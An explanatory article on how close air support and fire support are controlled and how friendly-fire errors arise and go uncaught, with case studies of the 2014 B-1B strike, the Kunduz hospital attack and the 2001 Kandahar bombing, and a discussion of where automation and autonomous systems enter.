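# Human-machine teaming failures in close air support and fire support with autonomous systems

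## How close support missions are controlled and where automation enters

Close air support is air attack on targets near friendly ground forces, coordinated in detail with the fire and movement of those forces. Fire support is a wider term that covers artillery, mortar, rocket, naval and air fire that helps a ground force. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, an undated handout for new officers, traces the Marines' practice of close air support to dive-bombing attempts in the First World War. An attack counts as close when the aircrew cannot plan it separately from what the troops are doing, and the handout sets no specific distance.

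Much of the procedure exists to prevent friendly fire, meaning fire that unintentionally kills, wounds or endangers one's own or allied forces. Brady (2020), a major who writes on air power, separates this purpose from the mission itself, which is to attack an enemy in support of nearby troops. He argues that many air attacks count as close support, but only some need the level of control that forces typically apply.

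The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a manual for all the US services, is the fullest public description of that control. A new edition replaced it in June 2019, and the services' current pocket guide, ALSSA's *JFIRE* (2023), has restricted distribution, so present practice may differ in detail.

### Who does what

The ground commander has authority over strikes inside an assigned area and decides which targets come first, what effect the fire should have and when it should arrive. The joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is the qualified person, usually with the ground force, who directs attacking aircraft and clears them to release weapons on the commander's behalf. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), which sets minimum standards for certifying these controllers, uses "JTAC" in place of the older "forward air controller".

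A forward observer watches the target and calls for artillery or mortar fire. For artillery, a fire direction centre turns the request into settings for the guns. *Close Air Support* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that some observers also pass target information to a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) but cannot clear an aircraft to attack. The aircrew fly the attack and release the weapon.

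The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold the ground commander, rather than the aircrew, responsible for the result if the aircrew have passed on all the relevant information they had and know which target is correct. This rule assumes that the crew can notice something odd and mention it.

### An air mission from request to damage assessment

Planned requests go into the daily air tasking order. A request that misses the cut-off becomes an immediate one, and an air support centre sends or diverts aircraft to meet it.

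On arrival, the aircrew check in with the JTAC and report their position, weapons, sensors and how long they can stay. The crew of an uncrewed aircraft also report its lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do if they lose contact with it. The JTAC gives the aircraft a holding position and height clear of other aircraft and artillery fire, then describes the situation on the ground. Units can label these updates with a letter or time stamp so that a crew can state which version they have.

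The next step is a short "game plan" that includes at least the type of control and the method of attack. The method of attack determines whether the aircrew must find the target themselves, as in a "bomb on target" attack, or need only deliver the weapon to the location the JTAC has given, as in a "bomb on coordinate" attack.

The JTAC then sends the nine-line brief, the standard message that gives an aircrew the data for the attack:

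1. the point from which the aircraft starts its run, or from which a helicopter attacks;
2. the heading to the target, and the side of that line on which the aircraft may manoeuvre;
3. the distance to the target;
4. the target's elevation;
5. a description of the target;
6. the target's location;
7. how someone will mark the target, with smoke or a laser for example;
8. the direction and distance from the target to the nearest friendly forces;
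9. how the aircraft should leave.

Remarks and restrictions, such as a required attack heading, follow. The aircrew then repeat critical data in a readback so that the sender can catch errors. The 2014 manual requires them to read back line 4, line 6 and any restrictions. It does not require line 8, the position of friendly troops, so an aircrew could mishear that line and still give a complete readback.

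The manual sets a stricter rule for bomb-on-coordinate attacks. The crew of every aircraft that will release a weapon must read the figures back from the weapon or the aircraft's system, and may not change the coordinates afterwards. This catches errors in typing as well as hearing, whereas a readback from a notepad catches only errors in hearing.

The next step is to confirm the target, which the manual calls correlation. The aircrew check that the coordinates fall where they expect the target to be, and the JTAC confirms that the aircrew have the correct target or mark. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require this on every attack. If friendly troops are close enough that the weapon has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of incapacitating them, the commander must also personally accept the risk by having the JTAC pass the commander's initials to the aircraft.

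As the aircraft begins its final run, the crew call "in", and the JTAC grants or refuses clearance. "Cleared hot" permits release. "Continue" lets the aircraft keep approaching without permission to release, which gives the controller a few more seconds to decide. Controllers say "cleared" only for real releases, so nobody drops a bomb on a practice pass.

An abort call stops the attack before release or, where the weapon allows it, before impact. The JTAC can make this call under every type of control. Stopping an attack after release is far harder because weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, and only some can shift their impact point in flight. The manual lists the Hellfire missile as suitable for such a shift and advises against trying it with the Paveway II laser-guided bomb. According to U.S. Marine Corps officer training, a GPS-guided bomb such as the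 GBU-38 cannot take new coordinates after release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call shifting a weapon in flight an option of last resort. Even with a suitable missile, the commander must authorise the procedure before the attack and the JTAC must approve an alternative impact point.

After the attack the controller assesses the damage and reports it to the aircrew. The commander can then decide whether to attack again.

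### What the controller must see or know

The three types of terminal attack control differ in what the JTAC has to see, and in how much a single clearance permits.

| Type | What the controller must see or know | What a clearance covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees both the target and the attacking aircraft, and judges from the aircraft's path where the weapon will go | One attack |
| 2 | Sees the target or has accurate real-time data on it from another source; need not see the aircraft | One attack |
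| 3 | Has the same knowledge of the target as in Type 2, and sets limits such as an area, a time window or a set of targets | Several attacks within those limits |

In Type 1 control, the controller watches the whole attack. This is a reasonable safeguard for an unguided bomb, because the aircraft's path largely determines where the bomb lands. A GPS-guided bomb steers for the coordinates in its memory wherever the aircraft is pointing, so the controller learns very little from watching the aircraft, and the useful check is to verify those coordinates. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against Type 1 control for such weapons.

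US guidance is inconsistent about how control type relates to risk. The U.S. Marine Corps handout reserves Type 3 for cases where a risk assessment has found a low danger of friendly fire. The joint manual rejects any fixed link between type and risk, and says that satellite positioning and digital targeting under Type 2 may protect troops better than eyesight under Type 1. The joint manual's position is more accurate for weapons that guide themselves.

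Type 3 control is not rare. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* reports that 15,592 aim points were struck in "kill box" interdiction and close air support during the month of major combat in Iraq in 2003. These two missions together made up 79 percent of the air attack effort, and much of that share ran under Type 3. The combined count includes attacks both near troops and far from them, so it doesn't show how many were close support.

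This form of control is also the closest existing procedure to giving an order to an autonomous system. The controller sets limits, the aircraft's crew read them back and choose the individual attacks, and the controller listens in and can abort. But a crew brings judgement about things the limits don't cover, such as an ambulance that has just pulled up beside the target.

### How an artillery mission differs

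An artillery mission starts when a forward observer sends a call for fire to the fire direction centre. The observer gives their identity and the kind of mission, then the target's location, then a description of the target and the fire wanted. The centre reads each part back. Its staff calculate the direction, elevation, propellant charge and fuze setting for the guns. They also tell the observer which guns will fire and how, in a reply that the U.S. military's *J-FIRE* (1997) lists as the "message to observer".

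Gun crews normally do not see the target, so they cannot compare it with the description as a pilot does in a bomb-on-target attack. Headquarters staff and the fire direction centre therefore do more of the checking. Before firing, they compare the target's location with known friendly positions, unit boundaries and areas closed to fire.

When the target's location is uncertain, artillery can check its aim by firing one gun first. The observer watches where each shell lands and sends corrections, and the full volume of fire begins only when the rounds are landing in the right place. An order to stop firing has no effect on unguided shells already in the air.

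### Where machines enter

The first step is sending messages, traditionally by secure voice radio. GAO describes digital messages as a supplement to voice. A JTAC can send the nine lines over a data link, a radio network that carries data in standard formats. If two systems use different formats, a gateway translates between them, sometimes losing part of the message.

Fire-direction computers do the gunnery calculations that soldiers once did with printed tables and slide rules. The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the US Army first fielded in 1996, does more than calculate. A manager at Raytheon, its manufacturer, describes it in AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, an article from the years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as a rules-based system that analyses targets and recommends how to engage them. That makes it an early decision aid, meaning software that identifies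 targets or recommends actions for a person to accept or reject. When the article was written, the system's developers were also adding data from friendly-force tracking, which electronically reports and displays the positions of one's own units, so that the software could check planned attacks against those positions.

Target-recognition software is relevant to lines 5 and 6 of the brief, which describe the target and give its location. It picks out shapes in video or radar images that resemble the vehicles or weapons in its training data. If the same software were also used to confirm the target, the confirmation would not be an independent check.

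Uncrewed aircraft have no one on board, but a crew may still take part in the mission remotely. A loitering munition is an aircraft with a built-in warhead that flies over an area before attacking a target. It can stay up for many minutes, so a controller has much longer to abort the attack than with a falling bomb, provided the communications link holds. Self-guided weapons steer themselves at the very end of their flight, when people have the least time to intervene.

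"Autonomous" is a loose label for this equipment, and three arrangements need separating:

- Under remote control, a person chooses each significant action and a radio link carries the choice to the machine.
- In automation, the machine follows a procedure whose goal people have already fixed. A GPS-guided bomb moves its own fins all the way down but never chooses where to land.
- An autonomous system chooses some of its own actions after activation, within limits that people set.

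One aircraft may combine remote control, automation and autonomy. The crew of an armed drone can fire a missile by remote control while an autopilot holds the orbit, and the same drone might choose its own route around a storm. Choosing a route and choosing a vehicle to destroy are both autonomy by the definition above, but they have very different consequences for troops nearby, so it helps to specify which choice the machine makes. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 uses the second kind of choice to define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

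Much of this equipment is in service in 2026, including digital messages, fire-direction computers, GPS-guided bombs, remotely piloted armed aircraft and loitering munitions that an operator directs. Decision aids that use target recognition are also in service. One is the US military's Maven Smart System, though it is best known for its use in headquarters rather than beside a JTAC. In Ukraine, small attack drones can keep following a target after the operator has chosen it, even if the link fails. These front-line strikes generally don't involve a JTAC or a nine-line brief.

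Uncrewed combat aircraft that fly much of a mission themselves are at the trial stage. Two US Air Force prototypes, intended first for air-to-air combat, made their first flights in 2025. As far as public sources show, an aircraft that would accept a nine-line brief, choose its own target near friendly troops and attack under a JTAC's supervision is still a proposal.

### Tight coupling, loose coupling and coupling failures

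The sociologist Charles Perrow offered useful terms for such arrangements in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous technology. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the next. The steps run in a fixed order, waiting is difficult, and designers must build in any spare time or alternative route beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise a substitute.

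Perrow combined this with a second property, complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect and cannot easily see. He argued that systems with both properties would eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators were. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were less pessimistic. They pointed to long safe records, which they attributed to training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to stop an operation.

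A close air support mission becomes more tightly coupled as it proceeds. Coupling is fairly loose during planning, when a JTAC can hold the aircraft, ask for the target description again or switch to another method of attack. Once the aircraft begins its final run, only seconds remain, and there is no slack after it releases a GPS-guided bomb.

Automation can leave more or less time to catch errors. The US Department of Defense told GAO that digital messages reduce human error and shorten the whole attack. The JTAC can use the time saved to confirm the target, but if the aircrew simply releases the weapon sooner, there is less time for anyone to notice a wrong figure.

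A coupling failure is caused, or allowed to spread, by the way people and automated parts depend on each other. Suppose a platoon advances 300 metres towards the enemy. The JTAC hears its exact new position by radio, but an autonomous aircraft overhead has not yet received the update. The JTAC orders the aircraft to attack enemy vehicles, but none within 400 metres of the platoon. The aircraft finds a vehicle 600 metres ahead of the platoon's old position, calculates that it is outside the limit, and attacks it, although the vehicle is only 300 metres from the troops.

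The JTAC knew the right position and gave a sensible order, and the aircraft calculated correctly and carried out the order. The failure occurred because "the platoon" referred to one place for the JTAC and another for the aircraft, so checking either one alone would reveal no fault.

A pilot and a JTAC can also make this mistake, and the labelled situation update exists partly to catch it. If the pilot reports an old version, the JTAC knows to correct it. An aircraft that replies only "target within limits" doesn't show the JTAC which position it used. To give the JTAC the same chance to catch the error, it would have to report that position and its age early enough for the JTAC to abort.

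## How people coordinating without autonomous systems make and catch errors

Pilots, controllers and ground commanders were confusing friendly and enemy positions long before any aircraft could choose its own target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the 2019 edition of their close air support manual, attribute most friendly fire to confusion on the battlefield and name four sources of it:

- someone misidentifies the target;
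- someone works from an inaccurate location or description of the target;
- someone sends or receives the target's location incorrectly;
- the ground commander or staff lose situational awareness, an accurate sense of where everyone is and what they are doing.

*Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology* (Larkin, 2005) quotes the same four causes from the 2003 edition, so the list did not change over sixteen years of new equipment. Each cause describes how an error starts. The error can kill someone only if everyone else involved also misses it, and the best evidence on how that happens comes from investigations of particular strikes.

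### What the counts include

Larkin, a US Air Force major, used official and press reports to compile air attacks on friendly forces in three wars.

| War and period | Incidents | US killed / wounded | Allied killed / wounded | All friendly fire as a share of US casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 11 | 11 / 15 | 9 / 11 | 17% |
| Afghanistan, to December 2004 | 4 | 4 / 28 | at least 16 / at least 40 | 7% |
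| Iraq, major combat in 2003 | 6 | at least 15 / 7 | 19 / 50 | at least 10% |

The last column shows casualties from friendly fire of every kind, including ground units shooting at each other, as a share of all US combat casualties. This share is a poor measure of how careful anyone was because it rises when the enemy causes few casualties. It also depends on who counts as a casualty. In Iraq, friendly fire caused at least 10 percent of US deaths and injuries combined, but about 18 percent of deaths.

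The number of attacks would be a better denominator, and for major combat in Iraq the 15,592 aim points mentioned earlier can serve as one. Larkin lists five incidents from that period, excluding a missile that homed on a US radar. That is about one incident per 3,000 aim points, which is only a rough guide. The rate near friendly troops was probably higher, because the aim points include attacks far from them.

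Not all the incidents were close air support. Four of the eleven in 1991 involved anti-radar missiles. In Iraq, at least two happened under a JTAC's control, but in another an F-15E crew picked their own target and mistook a US rocket launcher for an Iraqi missile system. Larkin's tables stop in 2004, and he thinks his figures for ground units in Iraq are incomplete.

No public source appears to give an error rate per nine-line brief or per clearance, so claims that an autonomous system would be safer or more dangerous than a human team in close support cannot be checked against a measured human rate.

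### The B-1B strike of June 2014

On 9 June 2014, a B-1B bomber dropped two 500-pound GPS-guided bombs on a ridge in Zabul Province, Afghanistan, killing five US soldiers and one Afghan soldier. US Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs the strike almost minute by minute, although the released version withholds many names and positions.

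The soldiers belonged to a US and Afghan force that had spent the day clearing a valley and was waiting for helicopters. The JTAC and the ground commander were more than a kilometre from the group that came under fire. At 7.49 pm the JTAC gave the bomber crew the group's updated position in the valley. The group's leader then sent some of his soldiers up the ridge to get them out of the low ground. One man's radio had a dead battery and another's had a broken transmit button, so the leader sent another soldier uphill to pass messages.

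According to the investigators, someone whose name they withhold heard over the team radio that the group of soldiers had split up, but the people arranging the strike did not pass this on effectively. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* gives a simpler account, in which the soldiers moved without informing their commander.

At 7.54 pm the JTAC gave the crew a suspected enemy position 500 metres from the group, on a bearing of 230 degrees. The crew saw muzzle flashes only about 150 metres from the group and, after correcting themselves, gave the bearing as 300 degrees. The two positions were about 470 metres apart. The flashes came from the soldiers on the ridge, but the JTAC accepted the flashes as the enemy's.

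He tried to rule out friendly troops by telling the crew that only friendly forces were wearing infrared strobes and asking whether they could see any. They said no, but they would have given the same answer if the ridge had held US soldiers. The strobes emit light at 0.81 to 0.91 microns, while the aircraft's Sniper targeting pod detects infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. Night-vision goggles can pick up strobes at up to about 7,000 metres, but the bomber was circling more than 8,000 metres away.

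At least one of the men on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet, and soldiers below could see it. The crew, the JTAC and the ground team all wrongly believed that the pod could detect it too. The investigators found that other aircrews and controllers shared this belief, and that the relevant manuals did not mention the limitation.

At 8.01 pm the JTAC sent the nine-line brief, which placed the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target. He had earlier placed them about 150 metres southeast of the target, more than 400 metres from the new position, and the crew still had the earlier position on their screen. Six minutes after the brief, the crew asked the JTAC to confirm that friendly forces were still 300 metres west. He said that they were, and urged the crew to attack. The investigators inferred that whoever asked had sensed something wrong, but nobody questioned the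 JTAC further. Nobody declared "danger close" either, which would have required the commander to accept the risk personally.

The bombs fell at 8.21 pm, after the crew had abandoned three passes because they confused the method of attack, entered data incorrectly and lost radio contact. The delay gave everyone about 20 minutes to compare the two friendly positions, but the crew were busy with the weapons system and the JTAC with the radio. The extra time did little to help them catch the mistake because they no longer thought there was anything to check. The investigators concluded that repeated reports of "effective fire" had created a false sense of urgency. They could not establish whether the troops were still under such fire when the bombs fell.

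The cause remained in dispute. A *60 Minutes* report later suggested that the pod was the real cause. In *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018), bomber crews replied that the limitation belonged to the pod and was not unique to their aircraft. But the pod and the people can both be at fault. The wrong position made the soldiers look like enemies, and the strobe check could not correct the mistake. Either a correct position or a suitable sensor would probably have stopped the attack.

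### The Kunduz hospital in October 2015

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF put the toll at 42 dead, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). The victims were civilians, so this was not friendly fire, but the case is relevant because the crew were supporting ground troops and the errors arose between the aircrew, a ground commander and a headquarters.

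The gunship's intended target was an insurgent-held building about 400 metres from the hospital it hit, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). The investigators found that neither the crew nor the ground force knew that the gunship was firing on a hospital.

General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the sequence at a Pentagon briefing in November 2015. The gunship's electronics failed in flight, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters. They also moved well away from their usual orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, which made their targeting equipment less accurate. The ground commander gave them the right coordinates, but the aircraft's system placed them in an open field. The crew looked for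 the nearest large building that matched the verbal description of the target and found the hospital.

When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates lined up with the correct building, but the crew had already decided that the hospital was the target and relied on the description instead. Just before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters as their target. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but did not notice that the coordinates matched.

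*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that US commanders had received the hospital's coordinates well before the attack. MSF also telephoned a warning during the firing. *Kunduz hospital attack* (Smith, 2015) reports that officers took 17 minutes to act on it and reached the gunship too late. The attack lasted 29 minutes according to the Pentagon and more than an hour according to MSF, Spokane Public Radio reports in *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015).

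Campbell called human error the primary cause. The equipment failures mattered mainly because they removed the easiest ways to discover the mistake. But a voice radio worked, and it carried the information needed to stop the attack.

The military now loads the list of protected sites onto aircraft before take-off, so crews can check it without a working link. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommended that units plan a main method of communication and three fallbacks. But the JTAC in the 2014 strike had such a plan and never tried changing frequency, because his radio had worked well with everyone else that day.

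The same investigation recommended removing unnecessary duplicate command systems so that every headquarters would work from one common picture. This should reduce misunderstandings between them. But if the common picture showed a wrong position, every headquarters would have the same error and no other display to check it against.

### When several reports agree on something false

Ray Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) describes a firefight in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The incident involved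 small-arms fire rather than an air strike, but a controller weighing reports from several people can also be misled when those reports agree.

Ramos doesn't explain why the reports agreed. The intercepts may have led everyone to expect the enemy, so the snipers and gunners interpreted ambiguous movement the same way. If so, the three reports gave him far less evidence than three independent reports would have.

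He argues from this experience that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat on the ground. He says software compares its inputs with statistical patterns, whereas soldiers infer intent from context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he does not think more data or computing power will enable software to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. He also concedes that software combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

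His own case supports the concession better than it supports the argument. Human judgement failed there despite experienced troops and good communications, and showing that people judge better than software would require comparing them on the same scenes. But the concession is also limited, because if every input pointed the same way, software that combined only those inputs would have reached the same conclusion as Ramos. It would have needed other data to find a contradiction, such as an accurate feed of his own men's positions.

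Coordinates can produce the same false agreement. Larkin describes an Apache helicopter pilot who, in February 1991, used a laser to measure the position of two suspicious vehicles. The measurement should have shown that they were inside friendly lines, but the pilot instead read out the last reported enemy position, which someone had entered by hand. Repeating that position made it look as though he had confirmed it. The ground commander heard the coordinates he expected and authorised the attack, which killed two US soldiers and injured six.

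In Afghanistan in March 2002, an AC-130 crew whose navigation system had failed worked out their position by hand and got it wrong. They then found armed men where they thought a convoy had asked them to look, but the men were part of that convoy. The coordinates matched what everyone expected, and the crew received permission to fire.

### Independent checks and common-cause failure

Two checks are independent if a mistake that gets past one is no more likely than usual to get past the other. A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that disables several safeguards at once, and it can make a series of checks much weaker than it looks.

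An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that 2 percent of missions start with a wrong piece of target data. One person catches 80 percent of such errors, and a second person, using a different source, catches 70 percent of those that remain. The share of missions in which an error passes both checks is:

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

In 10,000 missions, 200 would start with an error. The first person would catch 160 and the second another 28, so 12 would get through.

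Now suppose that the second person only looks at the first person's source again and catches nothing new. The result is:

0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

This means 40 errors get through instead of 12, even though the procedure still has two checks and two people have said "confirmed". If both people repeat the original wrong data, all 200 get through. Real cases may also fall in between. If the second check keeps half its value and catches 35 percent of the remaining errors, 26 get through.

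People, like machines, can all rely on the same false source. In the 2014 strike, the JTAC identified the target from video sent by the bomber's pod, so he and the crew were relying on the same sensor. The investigators judged it unreasonable to rely on that feed alone. The answer to his question about strobes depended on the same pod, so it added no independent check. Terrain was another shared cause of error, because it hid the soldiers from their commander and interfered with the radios he could have used to ask where they were.

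Fatigue can impair everyone in the chain at the same time, and U.S. Central Command names it as a contributor at Kunduz. Multiplying the success rates of several checks assumes that the people doing them fail independently, which is hard to defend for a team that has been awake and under fire for a day.

### What conversation adds, and when it fails

Conversation can expose errors that neither side would find alone, because each can hear what the other is assuming. A JTAC may hear a pilot hesitate before agreeing, but hesitation is harder to detect in the text chat that some remote crews use. When the bomber's crew corrected their bearing from 230 to 300 degrees, the change also gave the JTAC a reason to ask whether they were still discussing the enemy position he had given them.

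The wording of a question affects how much it can reveal. The crew asked whether friendly forces were "still" 300 metres west, and the JTAC could answer yes without checking. If the crew had said that their screen showed troops to the southeast and asked why the position had moved, he would have had to explain the difference. Asking for the source of a position, as well as the position, tests whether two people have independent information.

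People can coordinate an attack without stating the assumptions behind it, as happened in the battle for Nasiriyah in March 2003. A US Marine controller believed that no friendly units had crossed a canal, and gave two A-10 aircraft Type 3 clearance to attack north of it. Only his battalion commander could approve that type of control. According to the investigation that Larkin summarises, the pilots thought they were operating under Type 2, and therefore that the controller had positively identified the vehicles as hostile. The vehicles carried US Marines, and the attack killed up to ten of them, though investigators could not separate deaths caused by the attack from those caused by enemy fire.

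Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the Air Force Research Laboratory examined friendly-fire incidents from 2003 onwards and concluded that friendly fire increases when "shared cognition" fails, according to Anderson (2007) in *Humans Still A Factor In War*. Shared cognition is the common knowledge, communication and trust that let a team notice when one member has gone wrong. The researchers advised against concentrating on individual mistakes. Their conclusion fits both Nasiriyah and the 2014 strike. But because they started from incidents that had ended badly, their work cannot show how often teams with poor common knowledge still hit the right target.

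Anderson also describes ROVER, a video system that lets a ground controller see what the pilot sees and draw on the picture. The controller and pilot can use it to check whether they mean the same vehicle. It helps much less when the video doesn't show something important, such as the strobes that were missing from the B-1B's video.

The range of modern weapons makes errors harder to catch. Cook, Thompson and colleagues (2004) argue in *Human factors and situational awareness issues in fratricidal air-to-ground attacks* that aircraft can attack GPS coordinates from distances at which they have limited ability to identify what is there. Faster attacks may also be less accurate. Crews attacking from long range depend more on what other people tell them and are less likely to notice when that information is wrong.

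There appears to be no public study of how often readbacks catch errors in close air support, and the 2014 strike provides only one example. The crew entered a figure incorrectly, which moved one aim point by about eight metres, and then read back the altered coordinates. Nobody noticed until the investigators pointed it out, although readbacks are designed to catch this kind of mistake. The error did not affect the outcome.

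Theatre rules in Afghanistan, unlike the joint manual, also required crews to read back the position of friendly troops. But "300 metres west" was the wrong position, and a perfect readback would not have corrected it. Catching the error required someone to compare the message with the earlier position and hold off attacking until the JTAC explained the difference.

Refusing to continue is the strongest response a person with doubts can make. Before take-off, the B-1B's crew had reviewed words they would all obey immediately during the flight, including "withhold" and "abort". In the 20 minutes before the bombs fell, nobody used either word to stop the attack and settle where the troops were.

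## Errors in target data, messages and fire-direction computers

An observer measures a target's position with an instrument and sends it in a radio message. A gateway may translate the message into another format, and a fire-direction computer or an aircraft's system turns the position into settings for the weapon. Software along the way can check that the figures have the right form, such as a latitude between 0 and 90 degrees, but not whether they give the enemy's position.

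Target location error is the distance between a target's reported and actual position. Some of it comes from ordinary measurement. An observer usually starts from their own GPS position, measures the distance to the target with a laser and the direction with a compass, and lets the instrument work out where the target must be. If the compass is wrong by one degree and the target is 3 kilometres away, the reported position will be about 52 metres to one side:

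3,000 m × tan 1° ≈ 52 m

These errors grow predictably with distance, so a unit can allow for them when it chooses a weapon. It is much harder to allow for a valid value that belongs to something else.

| Wrong value | Where it can enter | Why it passes a format check | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's own position, sent as the target | Observer's device | It is a real and accurate position | A comparison with known friendly positions |
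| Coordinates on the wrong map datum | Observer's device, or any transfer between systems | The same digits are valid on both datums | A stated datum, or a comparison with a landmark |
| Missing field | Gateway | The receiving format may allow a blank | A notice to the sender of what did not get through |
| Default altitude | Fire-direction computer | Zero is a number | A comparison with a terrain map |
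| Old record of a friendly unit | Tracking database | It was correct when the unit sent it | A display of its age |

A map datum is the model of the Earth on which a map's coordinates are based. In Tokyo, the same latitude and longitude mark points roughly 450 metres apart on the old Japanese datum and the datum GPS uses.

Confusing units of measurement can cause similar errors. Suppose someone enters a latitude of 31 degrees, 30 minutes and 30 seconds as 31 degrees and 30.30 minutes. Thirty seconds is half a minute, so the correct entry is 30.50 minutes. The difference of 0.20 minutes moves the point by about 370 metres, but it may still fall in the right valley on the map and so look plausible.

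### The Kandahar bombing of December 2001

On 5 December 2001, a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound GPS-guided bomb on US special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The accident apparently began when someone misunderstood what a machine was displaying. The bomber was not autonomous, since it had a crew and a controller on the ground was directing it.

The most detailed public explanation comes from Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post report that relies on one unnamed defence official. The controller was using a portable GPS receiver that could also calculate a target's coordinates. According to the official, events ran as follows:

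1. The controller calculated the Taliban position in minutes and seconds for an attack by a Navy F/A-18.
2. A few minutes later he calculated it again in decimal degrees, which the B-52's crew needed, and recorded the result.
3. The receiver's battery died and he replaced it.
4. The receiver restarted and, as its makers had programmed it to do, displayed its own location.
5. The controller did not know about this behaviour and gave the B-52 the American position as the target.

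The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives much the same account, also from unnamed officials, and says that the controller failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after changing the batteries. The Americans had just had their first night's sleep in three days. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, written in 2014, instead says that the restarted device itself transmitted the wrong aim point to the bomber. If so, the figures could have reached the aircraft without anyone reading them. The two 2002 reports are more credible because they are closer to the event and agree that the controller passed the coordinates.

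Neither of them explains why the controller didn't use the result he had already recorded. The Los Angeles Times also found no record that he was wounded, which is surprising if the bomb was aimed at his own receiver, unless he had moved away by then. US Central Command had not published an explanation when Loeb wrote, and the Lawrence Journal-World (2002) reported at the end of March that the case was still under review. The battery account is plausible, but it comes from the press and not from a published official finding.

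The death toll is uncertain too. Three Americans died, along with five Afghans according to the Pentagon's first briefing, in *Defense Department Report, December 5*. Local fighters and officials later told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 Afghans had died.

As in the 2014 strike, a perfect readback would not have caught this mistake. Line 8 of the nine-line brief might not have caught it either, because it gives the friendly position relative to the target, so an error in the target location shifts both. If the controller believed that the enemy was 2 kilometres to his south, he would have reported friendly troops 2 kilometres north of the target. A crew plotting both figures would have put the target at the Americans' actual position and the Americans on an empty hillside, and would have seen no contradiction on the map.

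The crew needed a friendly position from another source to find the error. The coordinates for the F/A-18 could also have helped, since they apparently described the same Taliban position. But they were in a different format, so the mismatch would not have been obvious without a conversion.

The official who spoke to Loeb considered the mistake understandable and blamed poor training on the receiver. Training would help, but it relies on a tired person remembering an unusual feature of the equipment during an attack. Displaying its own location is a sensible default for a navigation receiver, but it is dangerous when people also use the receiver for targeting. A clear label reading "own position" would have made the mistake less likely.

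People also confuse friendly and target positions without a battery change. The Los Angeles Times (2002) describes another attack in Afghanistan, in which an F/A-18 crew member mixed up the friendly and target coordinates. The attack wounded five US special operations troops and killed several Afghan allies. In Djibouti in June 2003, a B-52 crew put the aircraft's cross hairs on a friendly position and bombed without making sure it was the correct target, according to a confidential Air Force report obtained by The Washington Times (2004). One US Marine died. The report blamed only the targeting crew, but the Air Force then opened a second investigation.

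### Message formats and missing fields

The US services use two main families of digital messages in close air support. K-series messages travel over ordinary voice radios and include a standard form for the nine-line brief. J-series messages travel over networks such as Link 16, a jam-resistant data link that many combat aircraft carry. Defence officials told GAO that the J-series messages on Link 16 were not originally meant for close air support and can carry only part of the information needed for it. Crews using Link 16 therefore still pass much of that information by voice.

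Because of these differences, some controllers and aircraft cannot exchange digital messages directly. An Air Force F-15, for example, can receive them only over Link 16, so a Marine JTAC needs a gateway to send it one. GAO did not report how often gateways lose information in translation or which fields were most at risk.

A missing field is most dangerous when a blank already has a meaning. If a JTAC restricts the attack to certain headings and the gateway's outgoing message has no field for the restriction, the aircraft's screen shows no restrictions, just as it would if the JTAC had set none. Someone relaying the brief by voice can also leave out a line, but a crew who hear line 7 followed by line 9 will probably ask for line 8. A gateway can provide similar protection by marking the field as untranslated and informing the sender.

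The Department of Defense originally planned a single system for all the services, but the services decided their needs were too different and agreed to build separate systems that would share a message standard. By 2020 the department had identified 15 changes needed to make those systems work together. It had approved ten of them, seven in 2012 and 2013, but in September 2020 none of the ten was fully in place across all US aircraft and JTAC equipment.

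Three of the 15 changes are particularly relevant here:

- Change 8 brings armed uncrewed aircraft into digital close air support.
- Change 9 lets a JTAC digitally control a network-enabled weapon, meaning one that can exchange data over a radio network.
- Change 12 allows a message to label coordinates as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile.

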